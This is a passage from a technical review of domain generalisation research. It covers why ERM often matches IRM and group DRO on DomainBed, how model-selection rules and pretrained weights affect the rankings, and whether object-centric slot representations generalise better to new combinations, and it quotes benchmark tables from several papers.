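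Two of DomainBed's seven datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (digits shown at a different angle in each domain). The others are PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (wild animals photographed at different locations) and DomainNet (345 kinds of object in six styles). Each domain serves in turn as the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per method and test domain, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

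Their version of ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets for which they list one. For example, it reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on OfficeHome, compared with 65.5%. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), heavy use of randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured training images, and careful tuning. They acknowledge that other methods might gain from the same techniques. But when all nine methods used them, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

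### Why the selection rule changes the ranking

Most of these methods have settings such as IRM's penalty weight λ, and someone has to choose among the 20 trained models without knowing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for doing so:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains with one training domain missing, measures accuracy on the missing domain, and repeats this for each training domain. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
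- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, because a real user would not have those images.

The rule matters most on Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
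| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a higher average than ERM only with test-domain validation, and only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM about 69%. With training-domain validation, IRM trails ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. Without DomainNet, IRM averages 71.1% and ERM 71.3%.

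With training-domain validation, all nine methods average between 51.5% and 52.0% accuracy across Colored MNIST's three very different test domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports that ERM's accuracy is about 72% and 73% when colour agrees with 90% and 80% of the test labels, respectively, but 10% when colour agrees with only 10%. IRM's scores are nearly the same. When the 10% domain is the test domain, a model that follows colour gets about 85% of the held-back training images right, while a model that follows shape can't exceed 75%. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on those images, so it discards the shape model even if IRM has found one.

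Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gives IRM only one training domain on Colored MNIST, because one of the dataset's three domains is set aside for testing and another for validation. IRM then has no second domain to compare it with.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting among trained models. Salaudeen and Koyejo supply one for their method, TCRI, which learns one representation for the causes of the label and another for its effects. The two representations should be independent given the label, so Salaudeen and Koyejo select the model that comes closest to this on held-out training images. TCRI's worst accuracy across the three Colored MNIST domains was 53.0%, compared with 10.0% for ERM and IRM. It scored only 54.7% and 60.1% in the other two, so its accuracy was stable but not much better than guessing.

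### The critique of pretrained weights

Networks in DomainBed's photograph and drawing tasks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that these weights leak information about the test domain. When the test domain is photographs, a network that has already learned to classify photographs depends less on generalising from cartoons and paintings.

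The test compared two forms of ordinary training. One updates only the last layer, so it relies heavily on the pretrained features, while the other updates the whole network, so it learns more from the training domains.

| Test images | Starting weights (ResNet-50) | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | ImageNet with labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | ImageNet with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
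| OfficeHome, average | ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| OfficeHome, average | Self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Learning from the training domains added nothing on photographs but 31 points on sketches, which look least like ImageNet. A method can therefore score well on some of these benchmarks by preserving its pretrained features, even if it finds nothing invariant in the training domains. With self-supervised weights, pretrained on unlabeled images, training the whole network was clearly better on OfficeHome too.

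Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods from self-supervised weights and tested each model on two unseen domains where the dataset had enough of them. These are averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs with varied backgrounds:

| Starting weights | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 69.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 72.9% |
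| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 65.7% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), self-supervised | 71.8% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 73.8% |

IRM still trailed ERM, but its deficit shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. The weights may not be the only reason, because Yu and colleagues also trained three times as long as DomainBed does on DomainNet, where IRM's deficit was again largest. They had found that the standard number of steps was too few for that dataset. SWAD, which came first in every comparison, looks for flat minima rather than invariant features. Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the model's weights barely affect the error.

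Newer methods have larger reported gains over ERM. The method in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) pulls the features of each class towards that class's average in other domains, and simulates the shift to a new domain during training. It averaged 73.0% accuracy across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, compared with 72.0% for SWAD, 68.9% for ERM and 68.5% for IRM. On VLCS, adding only the feature-alignment term to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. This suggests that some forms of invariance can help on these benchmarks.

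That comparison starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet images, which Yu and colleagues warn against. Its ERM and IRM scores for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome were probably copied, since they are identical to those in the older leaderboard that Yu and colleagues reprint. Neither study tests IRM on an encoder larger than ViT-B/16, and how it compares with ERM on today's much larger encoders is still unknown.

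*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading features and held out whole types of spurious correlation for testing. The models have 7 and 11 billion parameters and are no longer current, but greater size alone did not stop them from relying on spurious correlations. As the number of types in training grew, accuracy rose on the unseen types but fell on images without misleading features. The models may have swapped one set of shortcuts for another.

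### Do the benchmarks penalise spurious features?

ERM's strong results would be less informative if using spurious features seldom lowered a model's score on the benchmarks. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, which dominates PACS and VLCS, the test domain contains new kinds of image, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs. IRM targets the other kind, correlation shift, in which the same features appear but their relation to the label changes, as in Colored MNIST.

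Even under a correlation shift, a model that relies on the spurious feature can outperform one that does not. Suppose that colour in Colored MNIST agreed with 80% of the test labels instead of 10%. A model that followed colour would score 85% in training and 80% at test, while one that followed shape would score 75% in both. The colour model would score higher both times, so its reliance on colour would go unnoticed. With 10% agreement, the shape model scores higher at test.

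On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate out of distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks are misspecified because they lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. They dispute a common reading of the pattern, that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

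A follow-up found such shifts inside existing benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets for groups of images on which the pattern fails. They found coherent groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Averaging over the whole test set had hidden these groups. The search could have found a few such images by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for large groups with a common theme.

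Salaudeen and Koyejo had already shown how much one extra environment can change a comparison. They gave Colored MNIST a fourth environment in which colour agreed with the label either 70% or 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy in the environment with 10% agreement after training on the others. All settings come from validation on the test domain, so the scores are higher than a real user could expect.

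| Method | Trained on 90% and 80% | Trained on 90%, 80% and 70% | Trained on 90%, 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Risk extrapolation | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| Group DRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| TCRI | 56.4% | 49.9% | 65.4% |

Averaging colour's accuracy over the training environments explains most of ERM's improvement in the last column. With the 70% environment, colour predicts 80% of the pooled training labels and shape predicts 75%. With the 20% environment, colour predicts only 63%, so shape is the better predictor for ERM to use. IRM no longer beats ERM in that column. It scores between 52% and 57% in all four environments of that version, so it seems to have lost most of the shape information along with the colour.

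*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) has a theorem that supports the same conclusion. Under its assumptions, if the training data cover every combination of causal and spurious features, the best predictor for the training data is also best in every other environment, so ERM would need no invariance penalty. The assumptions can't hold for Colored MNIST, where every combination of shape and colour occurs in training but colour carries information about the flipped labels. The theorem also concerns the best possible predictor rather than one learned from limited data. Waterbirds contains all four combinations of bird and landscape, but its 56 images of waterbirds on land were too few for ERM.

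However, misspecified benchmarks do not fully explain IRM's results, because IRM also did no better than ERM on a benchmark that penalises reliance on the spurious feature. Salaudeen and Koyejo built a version of PACS in which an image's style is a misleading clue. The task is to separate urban subjects, such as houses and guitars, from non-urban ones, such as giraffes. In one environment the urban subjects are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings, in another the styles are swapped, and the third contains only photographs. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% in the two environments that mix cartoons and paintings, and IRM scored 30.3% and 39.0%.

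One version of TCRI scored 62.8% and 62.3% there, but only 65.0% on photographs, where ERM reached 97.6%. Such similar scores could mean that the model gives almost every image the more common label. IRM also scored exactly 62.8% in the first mixed environment when its settings were chosen using test data, which would fit that explanation. A model that ignores its input can be equally accurate across environments, so equal accuracy does not show that a method has found the causal features.

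*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that Waterbirds and Colored MNIST favour methods that use group or environment information because their spurious features are simple and change strongly. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets tend to be subtler and involve many features at once. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM had only a small advantage in the paper's experiments. IRM reached 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training images, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

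### Three ways to fail

A low score in a new environment does not reveal its cause. The representation may still contain the spurious feature, it may lack the invariant one, or it may contain both while the classifier relies on the wrong one. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to tell such cases apart. They measure four errors:

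1. The model's error in the training environments.
2. The lowest error in the test environments that any classifier could reach with the model's features.
3. The error in the test environments of the classifier that best fits training and test environments together.
4. The model's actual error in the test environments.

Suppose these four errors are 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The model fits its training data well (2%), and its features still separate the classes in the new environments (5%). A single classifier could serve all environments with 10% error in the new ones, but training found a different classifier with 40% error there, which accounts for the last 30 points. If the second error were 35% instead of 5%, the main problem would be that the features lack useful information, which no change to the classifier could restore.

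These measurements need labels from the unseen environments, so researchers can use them to diagnose a model but not to train it. Galstyan and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which environment an image came from, to check how much environment-specific information remains. This detects a spurious feature only if the feature differs between environments.

They found opposite problems on two datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, each environment has its own set of colours for the digits. The features separated the digits almost perfectly within each environment, but most methods misclassified over 80% of the images from a new one, because the features' invariance across the training environments did not carry over to it. The exception was a method that penalises any statistical dependence between features and environment. With a strong enough penalty, its error fell to 9%.

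The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled by whether it contains a tumour. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from features that did not separate the classes well in unseen hospitals. As training made the features more alike across hospitals, this part of the error often became large and unstable. Invariance seemed to remove useful information, although Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether it was the cause. They conclude that features that look the same in every domain are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

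The two datasets also differed in whether accuracy in a separate validation environment helps with model selection. It correlated with test accuracy on Colored MNIST, with coefficients from 0.31 to 0.98 depending on the method, but there was practically no correlation on Camelyon17.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO leaves the form of the representation open and changes which errors count most. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, used it to train for the worst group instead of the average:

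minimise over θ: max over groups g of R_g(θ)

R_g is the average loss in group g. During training, group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss. The Waterbirds rule that follows only the landscape has an average error of 5% but a worst-group error of 100%. A rule that follows the bird might have an error of 10% in every group. If the loss is the error rate, ERM selects the landscape rule for its lower average error, while group DRO selects the bird rule for its lower worst-group error.

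Group DRO's emphasis on the worst group has little effect if the network can memorise its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Group DRO therefore needs regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

Group DRO also depends on having groups in which the spurious feature fails to predict the label. In DomainBed the groups are whole domains, and a domain such as "cartoon" in PACS may not contain a group of images on which a particular shortcut fails. With training-domain validation, group DRO averaged 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ERM.

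The variants of Colored MNIST show the same dependence. With only the 90% and 80% environments, group DRO favours colour for the same reason as the worst-case learner of Dwork and colleagues. Adding an environment at 70% raises the worst-case error of predicting from colour from 20% to 30%, above the 25% error for shape, and adding one at 20% raises it to 80%. Group DRO's accuracy in the reversed environment was 26.0%, 36.4% and 71.4% in these three cases, the last close to the 75% limit for shape.

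Dividing Waterbirds into its four groups requires someone to label the landscape in every training image. Group labels also matter for choosing settings. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that selecting models by average validation accuracy gives much worse results than selecting by worst-group accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining starts from the possibility that ERM has already learned the invariant feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and co-authors proposed a procedure with three steps:

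1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction.
3. Fit the last layer again on a small set of images in which the spurious feature does not predict the label.

Suppose a frozen network provides two features, b for the bird and s for the scenery, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land". If the original last layer computes b + 2s, a gull in a bamboo forest gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the model calls it a landbird. In a balanced set, where each bird appears equally often in both landscapes, s doesn't help predict the label. Refitting only the last layer's weights on this set might give 3b + 0s, which gives the gull a score of 3.

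Kirichenko and co-authors found that ordinary training often learns the useful features, even when the model's predictions rely on spurious ones. In such cases the problem is in the classifier, and changing the whole representation is harder than necessary. It may also discard useful information, as seems to have happened on Camelyon17. But retraining the last layer on a balanced set uses information about which feature to ignore, and IRM doesn't have that information. Group DRO is the fairer comparison because it also uses group labels.

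Retraining the last layer can't help when the useful feature is missing. The PACS results of Yu and colleagues show how much this can depend on the new domain. A new last layer on frozen ImageNet features did as well as full training when tested on photographs, but far worse on sketches. Their experiment only partly tests last-layer retraining, because the frozen features came from ImageNet and the new layer was fitted to the training domains, without a balanced set. They also cite theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues that explains why full training can do worse when the pretrained features are good and the shift is strong. Updating the whole network can distort features that would have worked in the new environment.

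Galstyan and colleagues ran a similar test on Camelyon17, also without a balanced set. They froze a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its features:

| Training method | Features | Error, first unseen hospital | Error, second unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Learned from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM | Frozen | 13.8% | 7.7% |
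| ERM, no penalty on large weights | Frozen | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO | Frozen | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | Frozen | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The network in the first row was trained from scratch and had a different architecture, so the gap between it and the other rows can't be attributed to freezing alone. The frozen rows can be compared with one another more safely. Among them, neither IRM nor group DRO improved on ERM in either hospital, and removing the weight penalty helped more than either method.

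## Do object-level representations generalise better to new objects and combinations?

Benchmarks for scene-level invariance methods mostly change an image's style or the features that accompany its label, while tests of slot models usually change the objects. A test scene might contain an object in a new colour, more objects than any training scene, or a combination of shape and material not seen in training. Slot models have done better than scene-level encodings on several of these tests, but nearly all the scenes were synthetic, and the advantage shrinks when a larger network processes the encodings.

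### Changing one object or the whole scene

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested three common claims about object-level models: that their slots are useful for predicting object properties, that changing one object leaves the encodings of the others intact, and that the models withstand changes to the whole scene. They trained four such models, including Slot Attention, ten times each on five synthetic datasets. Three of the datasets, CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes, were also used in the original Slot Attention experiments. The other two show towers of blocks (Shapestacks) and a room with up to three objects (Objects Room). Two kinds of variational autoencoder served as scene-level baselines, bringing the total to 250 models.

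For each trained model, Dittadi and colleagues measured how well its masks matched the true outlines of the objects. They also trained small networks on the encodings of 10,000 images to predict each object's properties, such as shape, size and position. They then repeated both measurements on altered images, with these effects on the outlines:

| Change at test | Details | Effect on the outlines |
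|---|---|---|
| One object, new colour | Random change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Usually none, except for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes |
| One object, new shape | A triangle among ellipses, squares and hearts | Usually none |
| One object, new texture | Repainted in the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Moderately worse in some cases |
| Whole scene, occlusion | A grey square over 16% of the image | Slightly worse |
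| Whole scene, more objects | CLEVR scenes with more than the six objects seen in training | Slightly worse |
| Whole scene, cropping | The middle 44% of the image, enlarged to full size | Often much worse |

The occlusion test was mild because it placed the grey square at whichever of five random positions hid the least of the objects. Cropping makes every remaining object 1.5 times as wide and can cut others off at the edge. Together, the unfamiliar sizes and incomplete shapes may explain why cropping reduced performance the most.

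A model could still separate the objects but describe them incorrectly. For example, a slot model could outline an unfamiliar triangle correctly but misjudge its size. When one object changed, predictions about that object were often much worse, while predictions about the unchanged objects were about as good as before. Changing the whole scene reduced prediction accuracy about as much as changing one object reduced it for that object.

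Dittadi and colleagues also retrained the prediction networks on the altered images. This should have restored accuracy if the encodings still contained the right information in an unfamiliar form, as retraining the last layer can do for a classifier. Retraining did not clearly help after changes to one object and helped only slightly after changes to the whole scene, so the encodings had become less informative.

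In a thesis that includes this study, Dittadi distinguishes between inputs that are new only to the network that reads the encodings and inputs that are also new to the encoder. An encoder is a neural network too, and it can fail on unfamiliar images even if it organised familiar ones neatly. For example, some variational autoencoders learned to store a cube's colour and rotation in separate variables, but often got the rotation wrong when the cube had a new colour. Adding noise to the encoder's training images reduced this problem considerably.

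The comparison with scene-level encodings was less conclusive. The variational autoencoders usually gave worse predictions even on unaltered images, although a network could recover some properties fairly well from their encodings, such as colour and size in CLEVR. On altered images, their scores were often so close to those of a predictor that ignores the image that they supported no firm conclusion. They handled extra objects in CLEVR surprisingly well, often reconstructing the right number of objects with a few wrong details. Slot Attention sometimes failed on these scenes, even with additional slots.

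The prediction task also favours slots, because one small network can process each slot in turn. A network that reads a scene-level encoding must predict the properties of every object at once, and the objects have no natural order. Dittadi describes the comparison as "arguably still not entirely fair".

### New combinations of objects and of properties

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model may have seen teapots and blue objects but never a blue teapot. The parts can be whole objects, such as a gull and a boat that never appeared in the same scene, or properties of one object, such as a teapot's shape and colour.

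Slots have an advantage for new combinations of whole objects, because a decoder that draws each slot separately and adds up the results can draw a gull beside a boat if it can draw each of them alone. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) explains that the encoder must also recover the right slots from the new image, which ordinary training does not ensure. The paper shows in theory and in experiments that an autoencoder can generalise to new combinations if it has such a decoder and if training also pushes the encoder to invert the decoder on those combinations.

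The experiments suggest that this ability does not emerge by itself in models such as Slot Attention, although the paper calls for tests on more architectures and datasets. The theory also excludes images in which objects affect each other's appearance, for example by casting shadows. This kind of decoder does not help in the same way with a blue teapot, because a single slot has to draw the whole object and has never drawn that combination of colour and shape.

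Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, studied new combinations of properties in images of a single object. They left some combinations out of training and measured how accurately each model reconstructed them. The scene-level baseline was a Wasserstein autoencoder, which encodes the image as one vector. The table gives the squared error summed over pixels, so lower is better:

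| Combinations left out of training | Slot model | Scene-level model |
|---|---|---|
| A pill shape in half of the colours (3DShapes) | 9.8 | 180.3 |
| A heart at half of the angles (dSprites) | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| Four of twelve five-square shapes at half of the angles (Pentomino) | 2.2 | 10.6 |

The slot model in the last row was a simplified Slot Attention with a single slot for the object. Montero and colleagues count the hearts as a failure despite the low error, because the model found roughly the right shape and angle but drew the heart poorly. They suggest that the dip in a heart at a new angle is a small pattern that no training image contained. The five-square shapes test this explanation, because they have only straight edges and right angles, so the other shapes provide the missing patterns. The slot model succeeded on these and could even reconstruct shapes it had never seen. The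 error was 2.5 with one new shape and 2.6 with three, but it rose to 6.4 with six.

Good reconstruction did not make the properties easy to predict from the encodings. A classifier using the slot model's encodings identified the shape correctly for 97.7% of familiar combinations but only 49.9% of new ones. The scene-level model did worse on both, at 49.0% and 25.8%. The slot may have stored the pieces of a shape well enough to redraw it without encoding the shape's identity consistently. A predictor needs that consistency, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a label will remain predictable after a shift. Each result comes from a single training run.

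### Testing encodings with questions

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests compositional generalisation on scenes of three to six objects with detailed textures. It measures how well a second network can answer questions about an image from the image's encoding, a task known as visual question answering.

They generated new images in the style of three datasets. CLEVRTex objects have one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 possible objects. Super-CLEVR contains vehicles that vary in shape, size, material, colour and texture. MOVi-C contains everyday things, such as boots and frying pans, that vary in shape and size. For each dataset, Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of the possible objects for the test and trained on three progressively smaller selections from the rest.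 Their percentages give approximately these numbers of different objects in training:

| Dataset | Possible objects | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 192 | 154 | 77 | 38 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2,688 | 269 | 134 | 27 |
| MOVi-C | 108 | 86 | 43 | 22 |

The Super-CLEVR training sets had to include smaller shares of the possible combinations because new combinations were otherwise no harder than familiar ones. Every training set has 40,000 images and about 42 questions per image, so the hard sets contain as much data as the easy ones but less variety.

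Suppose a blue denim teapot is one of the objects reserved for testing. The training images include teapots in other materials and other shapes in blue denim. At test, the network receives an encoding of a scene containing the denim teapot, along with a question such as what the teapot is made of. It picks an answer from a fixed list of numbers, property values, "yes" and "no". Kapl and colleagues trained a two-layer and a five-layer version of this network.

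The main comparison is between DINOv2, a newer version of the DINO network, and DINOSAURv2, which groups DINOv2's features into slots. DINOv2 gives a dense representation of 256 vectors with 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers in total. DINOSAURv2 reduces these to seven slots, enough for six objects and the background, with 256 numbers each, or 1,792 in total.

The comparison also included two reference points. A question-only network never receives the image, so its score shows how well a model can do by guessing from the question alone. An oracle receives the true properties of every visible object instead of a learned encoding.

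### Slots against dense features

These are the accuracies on the reserved combinations, in per cent. The question-only and oracle scores come from the larger network.

| Training set | Question only | Dense, small network | Slots, small network | Dense, larger network | Slots, larger network | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 42.0 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex medium | 41.8 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
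| CLEVRTex hard | 41.4 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 45.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 44.9 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR hard | 43.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C easy | 48.7 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C medium | 47.8 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C hard | 48.0 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

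With the small network, the slots scored from 0.3 points below the dense features to 12.3 points above them (calculated before rounding). All the large gains were on CLEVRTex, and on the other two datasets the slots led by at most 1.6 points.

With the larger network, the dense features led by 0.8 to 3.5 points on the easy sets, and results on the medium sets were mixed. On the hard sets, the slots matched the dense features or led by up to 0.4 points. The accuracy tables don't report variation between runs, so differences this small are best treated as ties. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-level encodings are better when generalisation is harder, but this conclusion depends mainly on results from the small network.

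A second pair of encoders gave similar results. SigLIP2 is a vision encoder trained with text, and Kapl and colleagues built a slot version of it. With the small network, the slots beat the dense features in all nine comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With the larger network, the dense features again led on every easy set. On the hard sets, the slots led by 0.9 points on CLEVRTex and 0.7 on MOVi-C, but the dense features led by 0.8 on Super-CLEVR.

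Across all the encodings, accuracy on familiar combinations correlated with accuracy on new ones at above 0.9. Ordinary validation is therefore a better guide here than on Colored MNIST, but it can still favour an encoding that does worse on new combinations. On CLEVRTex medium with the larger network, the dense features scored higher than the slots on familiar combinations (93.4% against 89.9%) but 3.0 points lower on new ones.

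### Is the advantage due to objects or to size?

DINOSAURv2 computes its slots from DINOv2's features, so the slots can't contain any information about the image that those features lack. Any advantage must come from how the slots arrange the information or from what they leave out. The results fit this account, because the small network gained more from slots than the larger one, which is better able to find an object's properties among 256 patches. Dittadi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about variational autoencoders, whose encodings seemed to contain the relevant properties in a form that was harder to use.

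Slots are also much smaller than dense features, and this alone could make them easier for the question-answering network to use. To control for this, Kapl and colleagues compressed the dense features to seven vectors with a cross-attention layer. This layer learns to combine many vectors into a few, and they trained it together with the question-answering network. DINOSAURv2 beat the compressed features in all nine comparisons with the small network and in seven of nine with the larger one, losing by 0.6 points on Super-CLEVR easy and 0.3 points on Super-CLEVR medium.

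The slots' small size alone does not explain their results, because k-means clustering did much worse at the same size. On CLEVRTex easy with the larger network, seven k-means vectors gave 52.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the slots. With 128 vectors, k-means reached 80.6%, and on MOVi-C easy and medium it did about a point better than the slots. Kapl and colleagues also expanded the slots to the size of the dense features, which usually lowered accuracy.

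But the slots also had the advantage of adapting to the rendered scenes. Before introducing any questions, Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot model on each training set's images for 300,000 steps. The plain dense features and the clusters had no such training. As a cleaner control, Kapl and colleagues tried giving the same training to a compressed encoding without slots, replacing Slot Attention with cross-attention. This performed worse, but they say it may have needed more tuning. Separation into objects remains a plausible cause of the gains, though these experiments do not isolate its effect.

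Seven slots may also have been too few. On CLEVRTex with the larger network, 11 slots gave 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the easy, medium and hard sets, slightly better than the dense features on all three. Five slots, too few for scenes with six objects, gave 71.9% on the easy set. A few spare slots therefore removed the deficit on the easy set, although researchers commonly match the number of slots to the largest number of objects.

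### Computation and sample size

Processing 256 dense vectors takes roughly four times as much computation per training step as processing seven slots. On Super-CLEVR, the slots gave the best accuracy up to about four quadrillion operations. Beyond that, which representation was more accurate depended on the variety of the training data. On the easy set, the dense features matched the slots' best accuracy with 1.5 times the computation and were 3.5 points ahead with three times as much. On the hard set, the dense features did not overtake the slots even with three times the computation.

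These budgets cover only the question-answering network. They exclude training the slot model, and DINOSAURv2 also has to run DINOv2 on each image before it can form slots. The saving is therefore most useful when someone stores the encodings and trains several networks on them. Making the question-answering network even larger did not consistently help. With dense features on CLEVRTex easy, a 15-layer network scored 83.8% and a five-layer network scored 85.4%.

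Slots also needed fewer images when Kapl and colleagues varied the training set from 1,024 images to the full 40,000. On MOVi-C easy, slots outperformed the dense features at every size with the small network. With the larger network, the dense features caught up only when they had all 40,000 images. It is unclear whether the slot models themselves were trained on the same reduced sets. If they had already seen all 40,000 images, slots reduced only the number of images that needed questions and answers.

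The variety of the training images mattered more than their number for both kinds of encoding. Nearly every model did at least as well on new combinations after training on 16,384 images from the easy set as after training on all 40,000 from the medium set. But extra variety helped only when there was enough data. With up to about 8,000 training images on MOVi-C, the easy, medium and hard sets gave similar results, and neither encoding did much better than the question-only network.

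### Why even the oracle fails

Much of the problem lies outside the encoder, because even the oracle, which has a perfect list of objects and their properties, lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy on new combinations. After training on the hard sets, it answered at least 97% of questions about familiar combinations correctly. On new combinations, its accuracy was 76.2% on CLEVRTex, 67.0% on Super-CLEVR and 78.8% on MOVi-C.

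A likely reason is that the selection of training objects creates new correlations. CLEVRTex has 64 pairings of shape and material, and the hard set's 38 objects can cover at most 38 of them. If every teapot in training is made of red leather or rusty metal, a network can learn to narrow down a teapot's material from its shape, which fails on a teapot in blue denim. Separating the objects does not prevent this, just as it does not remove the correlation between a digit and its colour in Colored MNIST. The oracle fails even though it receives each property separately.

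More varied training data made a bigger difference than the choice of encoding. With the larger network, dense features scored 30 points higher on CLEVRTex when trained on the more varied "easy" set than on the "hard" set, although both contain the same number of images. The largest difference between slots and dense features in the comparison was 12.3 points.

### How far the results extend to spurious features

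A shift to new combinations of properties resembles a broken spurious correlation, but the two differ. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST include every combination of label and spurious feature in training, and they test how far a model relies on one known feature. Kapl and colleagues remove some combinations from training entirely and report average accuracy over all questions, including any that a network can answer without the affected properties. A model could therefore do well on average and still use the wrong property to answer one kind of question.

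The scenes also lack objects that usually appear together, such as a fishing boat and a gull, which are the type of spurious feature that slots should make easiest to remove. The objects in each scene are chosen at random from the allowed ones, so one object's presence does little to predict another's. Replacing the MOVi-C backgrounds with unfamiliar ones changed accuracy by at most half a point for either kind of encoding. But nothing in the design links backgrounds to the answers, so the networks would have gained little by relying on them.

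Evidence on corrupted images is less encouraging. Kapl and colleagues note that object-level models which do well on simple synthetic scenes can do substantially worse with complex textures, corruption or real photographs. They cite, among other work, RobustCLEVR, Drenkow and Unberath's benchmark for the robustness of object-level models. Textures also make it harder to choose a good model. On plain synthetic scenes, Dittadi and colleagues found that models with lower reconstruction error usually outlined objects better and gave more useful encodings. When Papa, Winther and Dittadi studied objects with complex textures, reconstruction error no longer predicted how useful the encodings were, but the quality of the outlines still did. Measuring that quality requires true outlines, which few photograph collections provide.

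All the images in these three studies are synthetic. In Dittadi and colleagues' scenes, an object's properties are also independent of each other and of the other objects. In real scenes they are often correlated; a gull, for example, is usually white and often near water. DINOSAUR can find objects in photographs, but that does not show that its slots support correct predictions after a shift. Kapl and colleagues leave real-world scenes to future work.

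## Does isolating the object remove reliance on the background?

In the Waterbirds images, unlike the question-answering scenes, the background predicts the label in training. Showing a classifier only the bird should therefore help, and it does when the bird can be isolated reliably. Several methods from 2026 use object outlines only during training, so they don't need to locate the object in new images. But removing the background can also discard real evidence about the label.

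### Classifying one object at a time

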